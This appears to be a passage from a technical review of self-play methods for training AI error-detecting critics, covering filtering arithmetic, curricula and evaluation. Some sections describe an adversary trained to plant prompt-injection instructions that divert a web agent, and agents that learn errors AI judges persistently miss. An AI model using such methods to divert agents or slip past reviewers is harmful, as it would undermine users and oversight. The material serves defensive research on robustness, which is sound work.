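A reward formula determines which detection rate earns the injector the most. The developer must still choose how many times the critic attempts each flaw, which flaws to give it, and what to change as it improves. Few experiments test these choices on critics, so most of the evidence comes from models that solve mathematics problems or use websites. Some of the advice below rests only on arithmetic.

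### How many attempts does each flaw need?

A detection rate estimated from K attempts has a standard error of

√(d(1 − d) ÷ K)

With eight attempts at a flaw with d = 0.5, the standard error of the estimate of d is 0.18. Halving it takes 32 attempts, so a developer with a fixed number of critic runs has to choose between rough estimates for many flaws and more precise estimates for a few.

This noise affects the choice of training data more than the injector's reward. The injector learns from many edits, so estimates that are too high or too low partly cancel out, although under some formulas the number of attempts also shifts the target. Filtering uses each flaw's estimate separately, so the errors don't cancel out. The table shows how a filter that keeps flaws caught in two to six of eight attempts handles flaws with different true catch rates.

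| True detection rate | Share of flaws kept |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.35 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 93% |

The filter's results depend on which flaws the injector produces. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 flaws have a detection rate of 0.1 and the other 100 a rate of 0.5. The filter keeps about 168 of the 900 hard flaws and 93 of the other 100, so almost two-thirds of the critic's training flaws are still too hard.

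The kept flaws also look easier than they are, because a hard flaw is kept only if the critic happens to catch it more often than it usually would. In this example, the critic caught the 261 kept flaws in 36% of the attempts used to select them, but it would catch them in only 24% of new attempts. If it caught them 36% of the time after training, the developer might conclude that the critic had learned nothing, even though its detection rate had risen by 12 percentage points. A fair comparison needs a baseline from new attempts made after selection but before training.

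Fresh attempts can improve the selection too. If the developer makes eight more attempts at each of the 261 flaws and applies the same filter again, about 118 remain and only 27% of them are hard. The whole process takes about 10,100 critic runs. Making 16 attempts at all 1,000 flaws and keeping those caught 4 to 12 times would take 16,000 runs, and 39% of the kept flaws would be hard. However, filtering twice keeps fewer of the suitable flaws, 86 instead of 98.

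More attempts don't correct a biased measurement. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan et al., 2026) trained an agent to fill in web forms and used a language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. In tests in a real browser, where a program also checked the submitted forms, the judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the attempts that failed the program's check. Suppose a model used to check critiques accepted 10% of those that miss the planted flaw. A flaw that the critic never finds would then have a measured detection rate of 0.1, and 19% of such flaws would pass the filter.

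### Separating the reward from the filter

The injector's reward and the filter on the critic's data can use the same measure or different ones. Huang and colleagues center both their tent-shaped reward and their filter on one half. Selvendran and Zhang point out that disagreement between models has long been used to select data from a fixed pool, whereas they use it to reward the model that generates the data.

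Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, use a different measure for each purpose. Their system has one model that writes tasks, a solver that responds to them, and a judge that scores each response between 0 and 1. The tasks include writing and advice as well as mathematics. Before a repetition penalty, the task writer earns

reward = 1 − average score

so it earns the most for tasks on which the solver does worst. After training the task writer, they generate a larger pool of tasks, have the solver respond to each one several times, and keep the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation. If a critic scored 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, the filter would prefer flaws caught about half the time, even though the injector's reward was highest for flaws never caught.

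In the paper's tests, *J-Zero* averaged 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers when starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 49.6 for Huang and colleagues' method. But only *J-Zero* uses a separately trained reward model as its judge, and Chu and colleagues didn't test other combinations of reward and filter, so the result doesn't show that separating the two helped.

Their reward also suits graded scores better than catches and misses. A solver's answers to a very hard writing task can still differ in quality, so the scores vary. A critic that misses a flaw in every attempt gets the same score each time, so the filter would have to discard more of the injector's work as the injector produced more such flaws. If the injector is instead rewarded for flaws that critics catch only some of the time, the filter should have less to remove.

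The reward can't replace the filter, though. Hashmi and colleagues rewarded their task writer with the same tent shape as Huang and colleagues, using six attempts per task. In one recorded run, all six attempts had the same result in 178 of the 300 groups in the agent's first training update, so those groups gave the agent no training signal. If every task had a true success rate of one half, this would have happened in only about 9 groups. The task writer had trained for only one round, so it may have come closer to the target later.

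Instead of discarding tasks outside a band, Hashmi and colleagues give them less weight. They multiply each advantage by

max(0.1, 1 − 2|p − 1/2|)

where p is the success rate they measured before the update. In a large group, this makes the update for a task with p = 0.1 about 12% as strong as for one with p = 0.5, compared with 60% under ordinary GRPO. Weighting avoids a sharp cutoff between 1 and 2 catches in eight, but the model still has to make all the attempts. Ranking tasks by spread, as Chu and colleagues do, always fills the training set, even when most of the pool is unsuitable. A band is the better starting point for a critic because Bae and colleagues compared several bands directly, although they did so on mathematics problems.

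They also train the critic on the same attempts used for filtering, which guarantees that every group contains both successes and failures. If a developer instead made eight fresh attempts at each of the 261 flaws in the earlier example, all eight would have the same result in 28% of the groups, mostly because the critic would miss the hard flaws every time. Reusing the attempts doesn't reward the wrong reasoning, because the catches are still ordinary examples of how the critic succeeds, even though luck affects which flaws pass the filter. However, the critic has to train on the attempts right away, before further training makes it different from the version that produced them.

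### Flaws become easier during a round

The filter measures each flaw before the critic has trained on the new data. Yang and colleagues write that hallucinations from their updated injector "quickly saturate" after a single round, leaving the detector little to learn, but they don't report how fast its detection rates rise. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on mathematical reasoning, the newly trained critic's detection rate for one injector's flaws was about 0.19 higher than the older critic's, which gives a rough estimate of the increase.

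Suppose the detection rate for a pool of flaws rises steadily by 0.3 during a round. If it starts at 0.5, it ends at 0.8 and averages 0.65. To keep the average at 0.5, it should start at 0.35. The table compares these starting points with 0.23, the target rate from Yang and colleagues' formula. The last column uses d(1 − d) as the learning signal and assumes that all flaws in the pool have the same rate.

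| Rate at start | Rate at end | Average rate | Average signal, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 91% |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 97% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 88% |

A starting catch rate of 0.35 is best, but it gives only about a tenth more signal than starting at 0.5. Yang and colleagues' target, which looked too low for a critic trained with GRPO, does slightly better than a target of one half once the calculation includes the critic's improvement. For the smaller rise in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the best starting rate would be about 0.40.

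Developers can lower the injector's target by changing its reward, and they don't need to lower the filter as well. With eight attempts, the reward x(1 − x)² has a target rate of 0.36. If the filter kept flaws caught one to five times instead of two to six, it would keep 94% of suitable flaws (d = 0.35) instead of 83%, but it would also keep 57% of flaws with d = 0.1 instead of 19%.

Bae and colleagues' experiments with mathematics problems give some support for starting with harder tasks. The experiments compared their filter, which measures success rates throughout training, with filters that measure each problem only once, before training. All of these filters aimed for success rates between 0.2 and 0.8.

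| How they selected problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| No filter | 26.3 |
| Measured once, with the untrained model | 26.3 |
| Measured once, with a larger model | 28.4 |
| Measured throughout training | 29.8 |

Measuring problem difficulty once with the smaller model, before it trained, did not help on average. Measuring with the larger model worked better, perhaps because its ability was between the smaller model's before and after training. Problems that the larger model solved about half the time would have been too hard for the smaller one at first and too easy by the end. The scores are noisy, but their ranking matches what the drift calculation predicts. Also arranging the problems by difficulty gave 26.7 with the smaller model's measurements and 27.8 with the larger model's, so ordering made little difference.

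### Keeping pace with the critic

A fixed target already adapts to some extent, because the detection rate is always measured on the current critic. Bae and colleagues kept the same thresholds throughout training and saved the problems that passed. The model in training consistently failed about half of its attempts at these problems. When they tested the untrained and fully trained models on the saved batches, both did worse on the later ones, so the same thresholds had selected harder problems as training went on.

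A developer could also move the target based on how much the critic improved in the last round:

next starting rate = 0.5 − (rise in the last round ÷ 2)

If the detection rate rose from 0.35 to 0.55, the next round would start at 0.40. The developer should measure the rise on held-out flaws from the same pool, because the critic may memorize the flaws it trains on. With 800 attempts before training and 800 afterwards, the standard error of the rise would be about 0.025. None of the systems described so far adjusts its target this way. Since the learning signal changes little around its peak, the benefit would probably be small.

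Shorter rounds reduce the drift in the detection rate. If a round half as long raises the rate by 0.15 instead of 0.3, starting at 0.5 gives an average signal of 97% of the maximum. The longer round gives the same average if it starts at 0.35. But with rounds half as long, the developer has to train the injector and test its flaws twice as often. Chu and colleagues use short rounds, with 5 updates for the task writer and 15 for the solver. Hashmi and colleagues' rounds take longer, and one ran for nearly 21 hours on two processors.

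Short rounds don't guarantee lasting improvement. In Chu and colleagues' tests, Huang and colleagues' method peaked after two rounds, while their own method, *J-Zero*, was still improving after ten. The rounds in both methods were probably the same length, because Chu and colleagues took most of their settings from Huang and colleagues.

Another option is to re-score flaws during the round, as Bae and colleagues do with problems at every update. They start with the problems the model has attempted least often, and they keep the batch size constant because they consider this important for stable training. The attempts at problems that pass are needed for training anyway, so only the attempts at discarded problems add computation. In the earlier example with mostly hard flaws, a critic would have to examine about four flaws for each one it kept.

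Re-scoring also reveals flaws that the critic has forgotten how to catch. If its detection rate for an old flaw falls from nearly 1 to 0.6, the flaw returns to the band and the critic practices on it again. Hashmi and colleagues keep old attacks in their agent's training data but replace the old success rates with new ones measured on the current agent. They choose the old attacks at random, so the agent still practices on some that it resists every time.

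Eight attempts per flaw are too few to identify reliably which flaws the critic has forgotten, so a developer who replays only those that seem forgotten will select some by mistake. A flaw with a steady detection rate of 0.8 is caught four times or fewer in about 6% of eight-attempt tests. Among 500 such flaws, about 28 would appear to have fallen to a rate of one half or below. Practicing on them does little harm if their labels are correct, because the critic still misses them sometimes. Average detection rates for whole categories are a more reliable sign of what the critic has forgotten.

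### Checking the labels again

The accuracy of the labels can also change between rounds. Chu and colleagues train their judge on pairs of answers, and they label one as better based on how they produced each answer. In one kind of pair, they prefer the solver's answer to the task writer's. In the other, they split the task into parts, combine the solver's answers to the parts, and prefer the result to the solver's direct answer.

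The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. For solver and task-writer pairs, it agreed with 87.9% of the labels at first but only about 66% later. For the divided tasks, agreement rose from 21.1% in the first round to 70–80% in later rounds. They suggest that dividing a task helps only once the solver can do the parts reliably.

Chu and colleagues used equal numbers of both kinds throughout, so in the first round the labels matched Claude's choice only slightly more than half the time on average. The judge still improved over the full run, but a developer who measured agreement each round could have left out the divided tasks until they became useful. Planted flaws may need similar monitoring, since a validity check that works on an untrained injector's flaws can fail once the injector learns the check's weaknesses. Checking a small random sample by hand each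 round would show whether the labels were getting worse.

### Shifting practice between categories

A critic's average detection rate can rise while the critic gets worse at catching some kinds of flaw. Hashmi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a web agent they tested on five kinds of form. During the second half of training, its overall success rate rose by 2 points and its rate on forms that required a calculation rose from 63% to 87%, but its rates on three other kinds fell.

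The learning-progress slope for each category could help the developer decide what the critic should practice next. Suppose that in one round the critic's detection rate rises by 0.15 for wrong comparisons, falls by 0.10 for swapped variables, and doesn't change for missing checks. The developer could divide 20% of the next round's flaws equally among the categories and the other 80% in proportion to the size of each category's change. Wrong comparisons would then get about 55%, swapped variables 39% and missing checks 7%.

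If a category's catch rate hasn't changed between rounds, the developer's response should depend on that rate. If the critic catches 95% of missing checks, they can be a small share of the injected flaws. If it catches 2%, more flaws of the same difficulty won't help much, and the developer should ask the injector for easier ones. The developer can specify both the category and the difficulty in the injector's instructions, which mattered more than the solve rate in Wei and colleagues' work on bug repair.

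Tracking the categories takes few attempts compared with training, but accurate estimates take more. Yang and colleagues' critic makes about 80,000 attempts per round during training. Testing 20 categories with 100 attempts each would add 2.5% to that number. At rates near one half, however, the change between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.07, so a rise of 0.10 could easily be chance. Using 400 attempts per category would halve the standard error, but the tests would then add 10% instead of 2.5%.

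A slope fitted over several rounds would be more precise, but it might come too late. Yang and colleagues ran three rounds, and Chu and colleagues ran only ten. The developer could instead test the critic several times within a round, though this would take more resources. With so few rounds, it may be better to divide practice equally among the categories and shift it only when a category changes a lot.

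### Starting with half-solved tasks and adding attacks later

A developer can change the reward partway through training instead of adjusting a target gradually. Hashmi and colleagues do this for a web agent that must resist prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction on a web page to divert the agent from its user's request. The agent trains in a simulator, a model that predicts how each page will respond to the agent's actions.

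Their training has two stages of three rounds each. In Stage 1, there are no attacks, and a task writer earns the most for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In Stage 2, the task writer stops training and an adversary learns to plant instructions. They use tasks that the agent completes in at least half of its attempts without an attack. They save several of these attempts, replay each one up to the point the adversary chose, insert its instruction, and let the agent continue. The adversary's reward, before a repetition penalty, is the share of previously successful attempts that now fail.

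This reward is highest when an attack always works, so it no longer favors intermediate success. It does exclude failures that happened without the attack, much as comparing a critic's verdicts on altered and original work helps exclude false alarms. The agent trains on 50% new attacks, 25% attacks from earlier rounds and 25% tasks without attacks.

The table shows how often the judge accepted the agent's work on 150 test tasks in the simulator. The attacked results are averages over three adversaries saved during training.

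| Training | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| Stage 1 | 79.3% | 54.3% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 81.3% | 57.5% |
| Stage 2 only | 76.7% | 57.0% |

The full method also helped against attacks by Kimi-K3, a stronger model not used in training, raising the agent's completion rate from 23.0% to 30.7%.

Starting with half-solved tasks made little difference to how well the agent resisted attacks. The full method's advantage over Stage 2 alone was only 0.4 points, less than the variation between evaluation runs. Without attacks, its advantage was a larger 4.7 points, but the full method also had three more rounds of training. Hashmi and colleagues trained each version only once, and they say their tests don't isolate the effect of any single component, including the mixture of old and new attacks.

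The stages also differ, because the web agent practiced ordinary tasks before it met any attacks, whereas a critic would practice on planted flaws in both stages. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a critic would benefit from training on flaws it catches about half the time before facing an injector that tries to escape detection.

It does show that a reward for complete success doesn't always produce impossible tasks. The agent still completed about half of its tasks under attack on average, although that average could combine attacks that always worked with others that never did. Chen and colleagues' zero-sum injector was similarly limited. If an injector is too weak to escape detection reliably, the choice between the two rewards may matter less. A developer could start with a reward for partial detection and switch to one for complete success only if the critic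 catches nearly everything the injector produces, while watching for flaws the critic always misses.

### A procedure for one round

The table combines these choices into one possible round with eight attempts per flaw. A step is marked "tested" if an experiment on error detection compared results with and without it, "borrowed" if it comes from another task, and "conjecture" if it rests on arithmetic or analogy.

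| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Measure the critic's detection and false-alarm rates on a fixed set of examples from each category. | Borrowed from curriculum research on arithmetic and Minecraft |
| 2. Set the starting rate to one half minus half of the last rise, or to about 0.4 in the first round. | Conjecture |
| 3. Hold the critic fixed and train the injector with a reward that peaks near that rate. | Retraining the injector: tested on hallucinations. The choice of rate: conjecture |
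| 4. Run the validity check on the new flaws and inspect a random sample by hand. | Validity check: tested on hallucinations, but only for its effect on the injector's output. Inspection every round: conjecture |
| 5. Make eight attempts at each valid flaw and keep those caught two to six times. | Borrowed from mathematics problems |
| 6. If the critic's training can't re-score flaws as it proceeds, make eight fresh attempts at each kept flaw and filter again. | Conjecture |
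| 7. Make half of the training data flawless. In the other half, use two new flaws for every old one. | Balanced data: used for hallucinations but not tested separately. Ratio of new to old: borrowed from web agents |
| 8. Train the critic, re-scoring flaws during the round if possible and skipping those outside the band. | Borrowed from mathematics problems |
| 9. Repeat the measurements from step 1, test the critic on unused flaws from the new pool, and adjust the next round's target and categories. | Conjecture |

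A developer who lacks the resources for every step should probably drop the moving target and keep re-scoring. Re-scoring raised scores in Bae and colleagues' experiments, while the calculations suggest that moving the target would add only a little to the learning signal.

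## Does the critic then catch real errors and flaws it used to miss every time?

A critic could go through many such rounds, catch about half of each new batch of flaws, and still be of little use. Developers want it to find errors that models and programmers make unprompted, including errors it currently misses every time. A reward based only on the detection rate doesn't encourage the injector to produce either kind of error.

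Unrealistic planted bugs were a problem before language models became critics. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes detectors that reached over 90% accuracy on planted bugs, but fewer than 10% of their reports were correct when they scanned real software. The paper attributes this to the difference between planted and real bugs, and proposes training on planted bugs first and real ones afterwards. But real code is also mostly correct, which by itself lowers the share of reports that are right. If a detector catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of correct functions, 90% of its reports are right when half the functions have bugs, but only 8% are right when one in a hundred does.

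### Half-solved bugs that became less realistic

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs in Python functions and to repair them. The model plants four bugs per task and makes four attempts to repair each one, given the output of the failed tests. The reward for planting bugs depends on the share of repair attempts that succeed.

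| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The edited program doesn't run, or passes every test | −1 |
| 25% to 75% of repairs succeed | 1 |
| All repairs succeed, or none do | −0.2 |
| Anything else | 0 |

With four attempts per bug, a bug solved one, two or three times earns a reward of 1, while a bug solved every time or never gets a small penalty. The average reward is highest, at 0.85, when the true solve rate is one half.

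Self-play worked as intended on the model's own bugs. The injector's bugs became harder for a saved version of the repairing model, and the repairing model got better at fixing bugs from a saved version of the injector. On bugs from other sources, the repair rate rose early in training and then fell, especially for bugs that people had written or edited. The tests confirm that an edit breaks the program, but not that anyone would make such a mistake. Using one model for both roles doesn't fully explain the decline, since separate models did no better.

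Anchoring changes the training in two ways, both using 900 reference bugs from the sources that the developers care about. The repairing model sometimes practices on a reference bug instead of a new one. The injector also receives a bonus for bugs that resemble the reference bugs:

reward for a valid bug = reward from the table + 0.2 × (similarity − running average)

To measure similarity, a separate model converts each edit into a list of numbers, which the system compares with the five closest reference edits. The system also limits the size of the bonus. Even at a weight of only 0.2, the bonus can determine what the injector learns. If all four bugs for a task have mixed results, they get the same reward from the table, so only the similarity bonus distinguishes them under GRPO. This happens for 59% of tasks when true solve rates are one half.

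The table shows the share of bugs repaired from each of four sources. Each source has 127 bugs, and all four use the same programming tasks and tests.

| Source of the bugs | No training | Frozen injector | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by people | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model errors edited by people | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Errors by Qwen-7B | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
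| Errors by gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Practicing on reference bugs alone raised the self-play average by only 0.4 points, and the similarity bonus alone raised it by only 1.8, but combining them, as the full method does, raised it by 7.0.

Ordinary self-play doesn't fall below the untrained model in this table, probably because Choi and colleagues used validation bugs from all four sources to choose which saved version to test. A developer without realistic validation bugs wouldn't know when to stop training. In another of their comparisons, ordinary self-play repaired only 31.7% of the bugs planted by people, about half the rate in the table. They don't explain the difference, but they may have tested a later version of the model.

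The reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs, though from different tasks, so the table shows the method under favorable conditions. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 Python bugs, the model repaired 55.0% before self-play, 58.7% after ordinary self-play and 60.3% after anchored self-play. Ordinary self-play accounted for most of that gain. When the researchers trained on DebugBench tasks instead, anchoring made a larger difference, raising the rate from 58.7% to 66.3%.

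A developer could anchor an error injector in the same way, perhaps with few examples, since as few as 50 reference bugs helped with repair. But the bonus favors errors that resemble known ones, so it can't make up for kinds of error missing from the reference set.

### Planted flaws and natural errors

Annotators made the bugs in the table's first row by editing correct solutions, so those bugs are planted too. The only fully natural errors are the ones Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b made while trying to solve the tasks. The untrained model repaired 58% of the planted bugs but only 7% of the natural errors. Stronger models also had more trouble with the natural errors. GPT-5.2, for example, repaired 68% of the planted bugs and 45% to 50% of the natural ones. An edit leaves most of a correct solution intact, whereas a model that misunderstands a task may get several parts of the solution wrong.

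Practice on planted bugs carried over to natural ones in the best comparison for critics, which comes from McAleese and colleagues. They trained CriticGPT mostly on planted bugs and also tested it on bugs that ChatGPT had produced unprompted. Contractors preferred its critiques of the natural bugs to human critiques 63% of the time. It also found more of the problems, and invented fewer false ones, than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

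But the training on planted bugs didn't carry over evenly to natural ones. Before the team added a search step that produced longer critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, it could be less thorough than the production version of ChatGPT, which had more training. If an injector favors a few kinds of flaw, the critic may similarly stop reporting the others.

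The natural bugs in this test were also ones a human rater had already noticed. To look for errors people had missed, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't quite fair because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but the critic did find errors a rater had overlooked. It was much less useful on difficult competition programs, where its critiques didn't significantly help contractors choose the working solution from a pair.

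Realistic flaws may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on planted errors to teach them to notice and correct their own. On multiplication, the planted errors included nearly all the mistakes the model made naturally, many of them frequently, but the training still didn't produce self-correction. Correcting one's own work partway through differs from reviewing a finished answer, so this result is only a reason for caution about critics.

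### What a test on real bugs measures

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tests code review on bugs from the history of real projects. Reviewers caught about half of these bugs before the code was merged. The other half got through, and the researchers traced them back from later repairs to the change that introduced them. A review agent sees the original change without being told that it contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models judge whether any finding matches the known bug.

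Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of 1,000 such bugs within its first five findings. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. On two large private code repositories, the results fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of their bugs were visible in the change itself.

These percentages depend on how many findings count. Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 13.6 points when the first five findings counted, but by only about 3.5 points when just the first one did. It also listed about 6.3 findings per review, compared with 2.8 for Opus 4.8. Much of its advantage may therefore come from reporting more, and the test doesn't measure how many of the extra findings were false alarms. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) scores the usefulness of comments as well as detection. The strongest agent it tested found only about a third of the known defects, but the results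 aren't directly comparable because the two benchmarks use different bugs and agents.

The experiment did not use an injector to train any of these agents, so its results are not evidence about the training methods discussed here. A developer could run the same test before and after self-play to see whether a critic had improved on real bugs. But such a test leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which may include the ones a critic is most likely to miss.

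### Errors that judges keep missing

If a critic never catches an error, the people relying on it get no warning. Rewarding the injector for flaws the critic catches only some of the time discourages it from planting ones the critic always misses, and a filter on the detection rate removes any it plants anyway. Training therefore concentrates on errors the critic already catches sometimes.

In *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) show that strong models have blind spots that persist across proofs. They had AI agents plant logical errors in sound mathematical proofs, and a separate agent confirmed that each error broke part of the argument. Judges based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then listed every error they could find. On new proofs, errors modeled on earlier successes were 1.5 times as likely as other planted errors to escape GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.5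 times as likely to escape Claude Opus 5.

More reasoning didn't remove these weaknesses. The researchers took 12 planted errors that each judge had missed and asked the same model to review them again at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol still missed about half, and Claude Opus 5 missed all of them, although two of its reviews ended without a result. The other model also missed a substantial share of the hardest errors, so adding a second critic from a different company would catch some of the errors the first one misses, but not all.

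Even ten misses in ten reviews are compatible with an average detection rate of up to about 26%, so these tests don't show that the rate was exactly zero. Shabadi and colleagues also chose errors for being hard to catch, so their results don't measure how often judges miss natural mistakes. And an error in one step of a proof doesn't always make the conclusion false. Still, the experiment shows that a strong judge can miss real errors repeatedly. A reward for partial detection would give an injector little reason to plant such errors.

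### Can easier flaws bring the missed ones within reach?

One reply is that the critic doesn't need to practice on these flaws yet. It can learn from easier ones, and as it improves, it will occasionally catch some of the flaws it used to miss every time. The injector will then be rewarded for planting them.

Results on mathematics problems partly support this. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model never solved 147 of 2,000 competition problems in 64 attempts at each. They then trained it with GRPO on the full set for 1,200 updates. Most of the progress on the 147 problems came in the first 300 to 400 updates. Practice on other problems helped the model solve some of the 147, but at the end it still failed all eight attempts at more than three-quarters of them.

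Easier versions of the same task may help more than a general mixture. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied a model that never succeeded at a graph search task. Several changes to the learning algorithm failed, but adding easy examples of the task let the model learn. This works only if the model can solve some of the easy examples from the start, and the paper tested only graph search.

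Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, provide the strongest evidence for the reply. They wanted a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In each round, a second model writes a simpler, related theorem for every theorem that remains unproved. Its reward is

reward = solve-rate reward × guide's score

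The solve-rate reward is 1 minus the solve rate, but it is 0 if the prover never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide is a third model that judges whether the new theorem is clear and relevant to the unproved one.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues estimate that its eventual solve rate would be 7% higher than with the best ordinary reinforcement learning they tried. Their estimates varied by about 1.1% when they left out some of the data. For the last 300 theorems to be solved, the simpler versions became usable for training more often as the prover got closer to a solution. This fits the idea that the simpler versions act as stepping stones, but the prover's general improvement could also explain it.

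The target theorems and the guide both mattered. Without the guide, over 80% of the new theorems had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", and the theorems became long and convoluted. They earned the solve-rate reward but didn't help with the unproved theorems. The new theorems also degenerated when the model wrote them without seeing an unproved one.

For critics, the evidence suggests giving the injector specific missed flaws and asking for easier versions, rather than relying on it to find them on its own. If a critic always missed the faulty comparison in a long search function, the injector could plant the same mistake in a shorter function or change the mistake so that the function fails on more inputs. None of these experiments trained a critic, though, and a critic could learn to find the easier version from clues that the original doesn't have.

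### Three ways to train on flaws the critic never catches

A developer can also train the critic directly on the known location of a missed flaw, but the critic may learn those examples without learning to find other flaws. When Choi and colleagues trained a model to copy correct repairs, its success rate rose by 3 to 4 points on natural model errors but fell from 58.3% to 46.5% on bugs planted by people. Finding a flaw takes a shorter answer than rewriting a program, so a critic's performance might drop less, but a developer would need to check.

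Hints that gradually disappear let the critic learn from its own attempts. Zhu and Han had a stronger model write a solution to each problem their model never solved, then showed their model the first few steps. Showing it a quarter of the steps raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 2.2% to 34.0%. In their preferred method, the system shows a random number of steps, up to a limit for each problem. If at least half the attempts succeed with fewer steps than the limit, the limit drops to that number and never goes back up.

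They trained this way on only 128 problems. The table compares the results with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000, including accuracy on 22 held-out problems that the untrained model had also failed to solve in 64 attempts.

| Training | Average of nine benchmarks | The 22 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 0.6% |
| GRPO on 2,000 problems | 44.3% | 23.9% |
| Hints at five fixed levels | 45.2% | 25.6% |
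| Hints with a falling limit | 47.3% | 31.8% |

The lead of 7.9 points on the held-out problems is fewer than two problems, so it is weak evidence by itself. A smaller model showed a similar lead, 23.3% against 16.5%. The methods with hints also had help from a stronger model, which ordinary GRPO did not have. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that guidance on a few selected problems raised the chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary training did.

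A critic's developer wouldn't need a stronger model to write location hints. The developer could first tell the critic to check lines 3 to 5, then a wider range, and finally the whole function. Flawless functions would need the same hints, or the critic would learn that a hint means there is an error.

The third option is to reserve a share of the training data for real flaws that the critic never catches. Under GRPO, this does little by itself, because the critic would catch nothing in most groups of attempts at these flaws. The 147 unsolved problems made up 7% of the data in Zhu and Han's ordinary training run, and most stayed unsolved. The reserved flaws are more useful as material for the other two methods, or for the injector, which can write easier versions of them.

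Flaws that the critic never catches also need a stricter validity check, because more of them are likely to be harmless edits. Suppose the check accepts 900 real flaws, 45 of which the critic never catches, and 10 out of 100 harmless edits. If the critic never reports the harmless edits, they make up about 1% of all accepted edits but 18% of those it never catches. Inspecting these 55 edits by hand would prevent a lot of bad training.

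Fading hints seem the best of the three methods to try first, because they improved results on problems outside the training set. The other two have less support, and no experiment has compared all three on a critic.

### Counting misses on a fixed set

The critic's detection rate on the injector's newest flaws stays near the target whether the critic improves or gets worse, so it can't show whether the training worked. If the critic improves, the injector learns to plant harder flaws, and if the critic gets worse, the injector can earn its reward with easier ones. In Li and colleagues' question-writing system, for example, the solver's success rate on new questions barely changed while its benchmark scores rose.

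Developers therefore need a fixed set of examples that neither the injector nor the critic trains on. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests a system for finding errors in mathematical optimization models, shows how to divide such a set into flawless models, models with planted errors, and models with natural errors. For the natural errors, 13 language models each attempted the same 484 problems, and experts labeled all 6,292 results. If a critic improved only on planted errors, it would have learned something about the injector but not about real mistakes. Its results on the flawless models would show whether it was simply reporting more errors.

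A critic's average detection rate can rise even if it still misses some flaws every time. Suppose a critic catches each of 60 flaws half the time and never catches another 40, for an average of 30%. If training raises its detection rate on the first 60 to 90%, the average rises to 54%, but the critic still never catches the other 40. Developers should report the share of flaws missed in every attempt alongside the average.

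That share depends on the number of attempts. A critic that catches a flaw 5% of the time will miss it in all of 16 attempts 44% of the time, but in all of 64 attempts only about 4% of the time, so every round has to use the same number. Testing 100 flaws 64 times each takes 6,400 critic runs, about 8% of the attempts the hallucination critic described earlier makes in one round of training. As with filtering, the starting rate for the never-caught flaws should come from fresh attempts.

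The fixed set should also include errors that the critic catches at the start, because a test made up only of errors it initially missed wouldn't reveal new blind spots like CriticGPT's.
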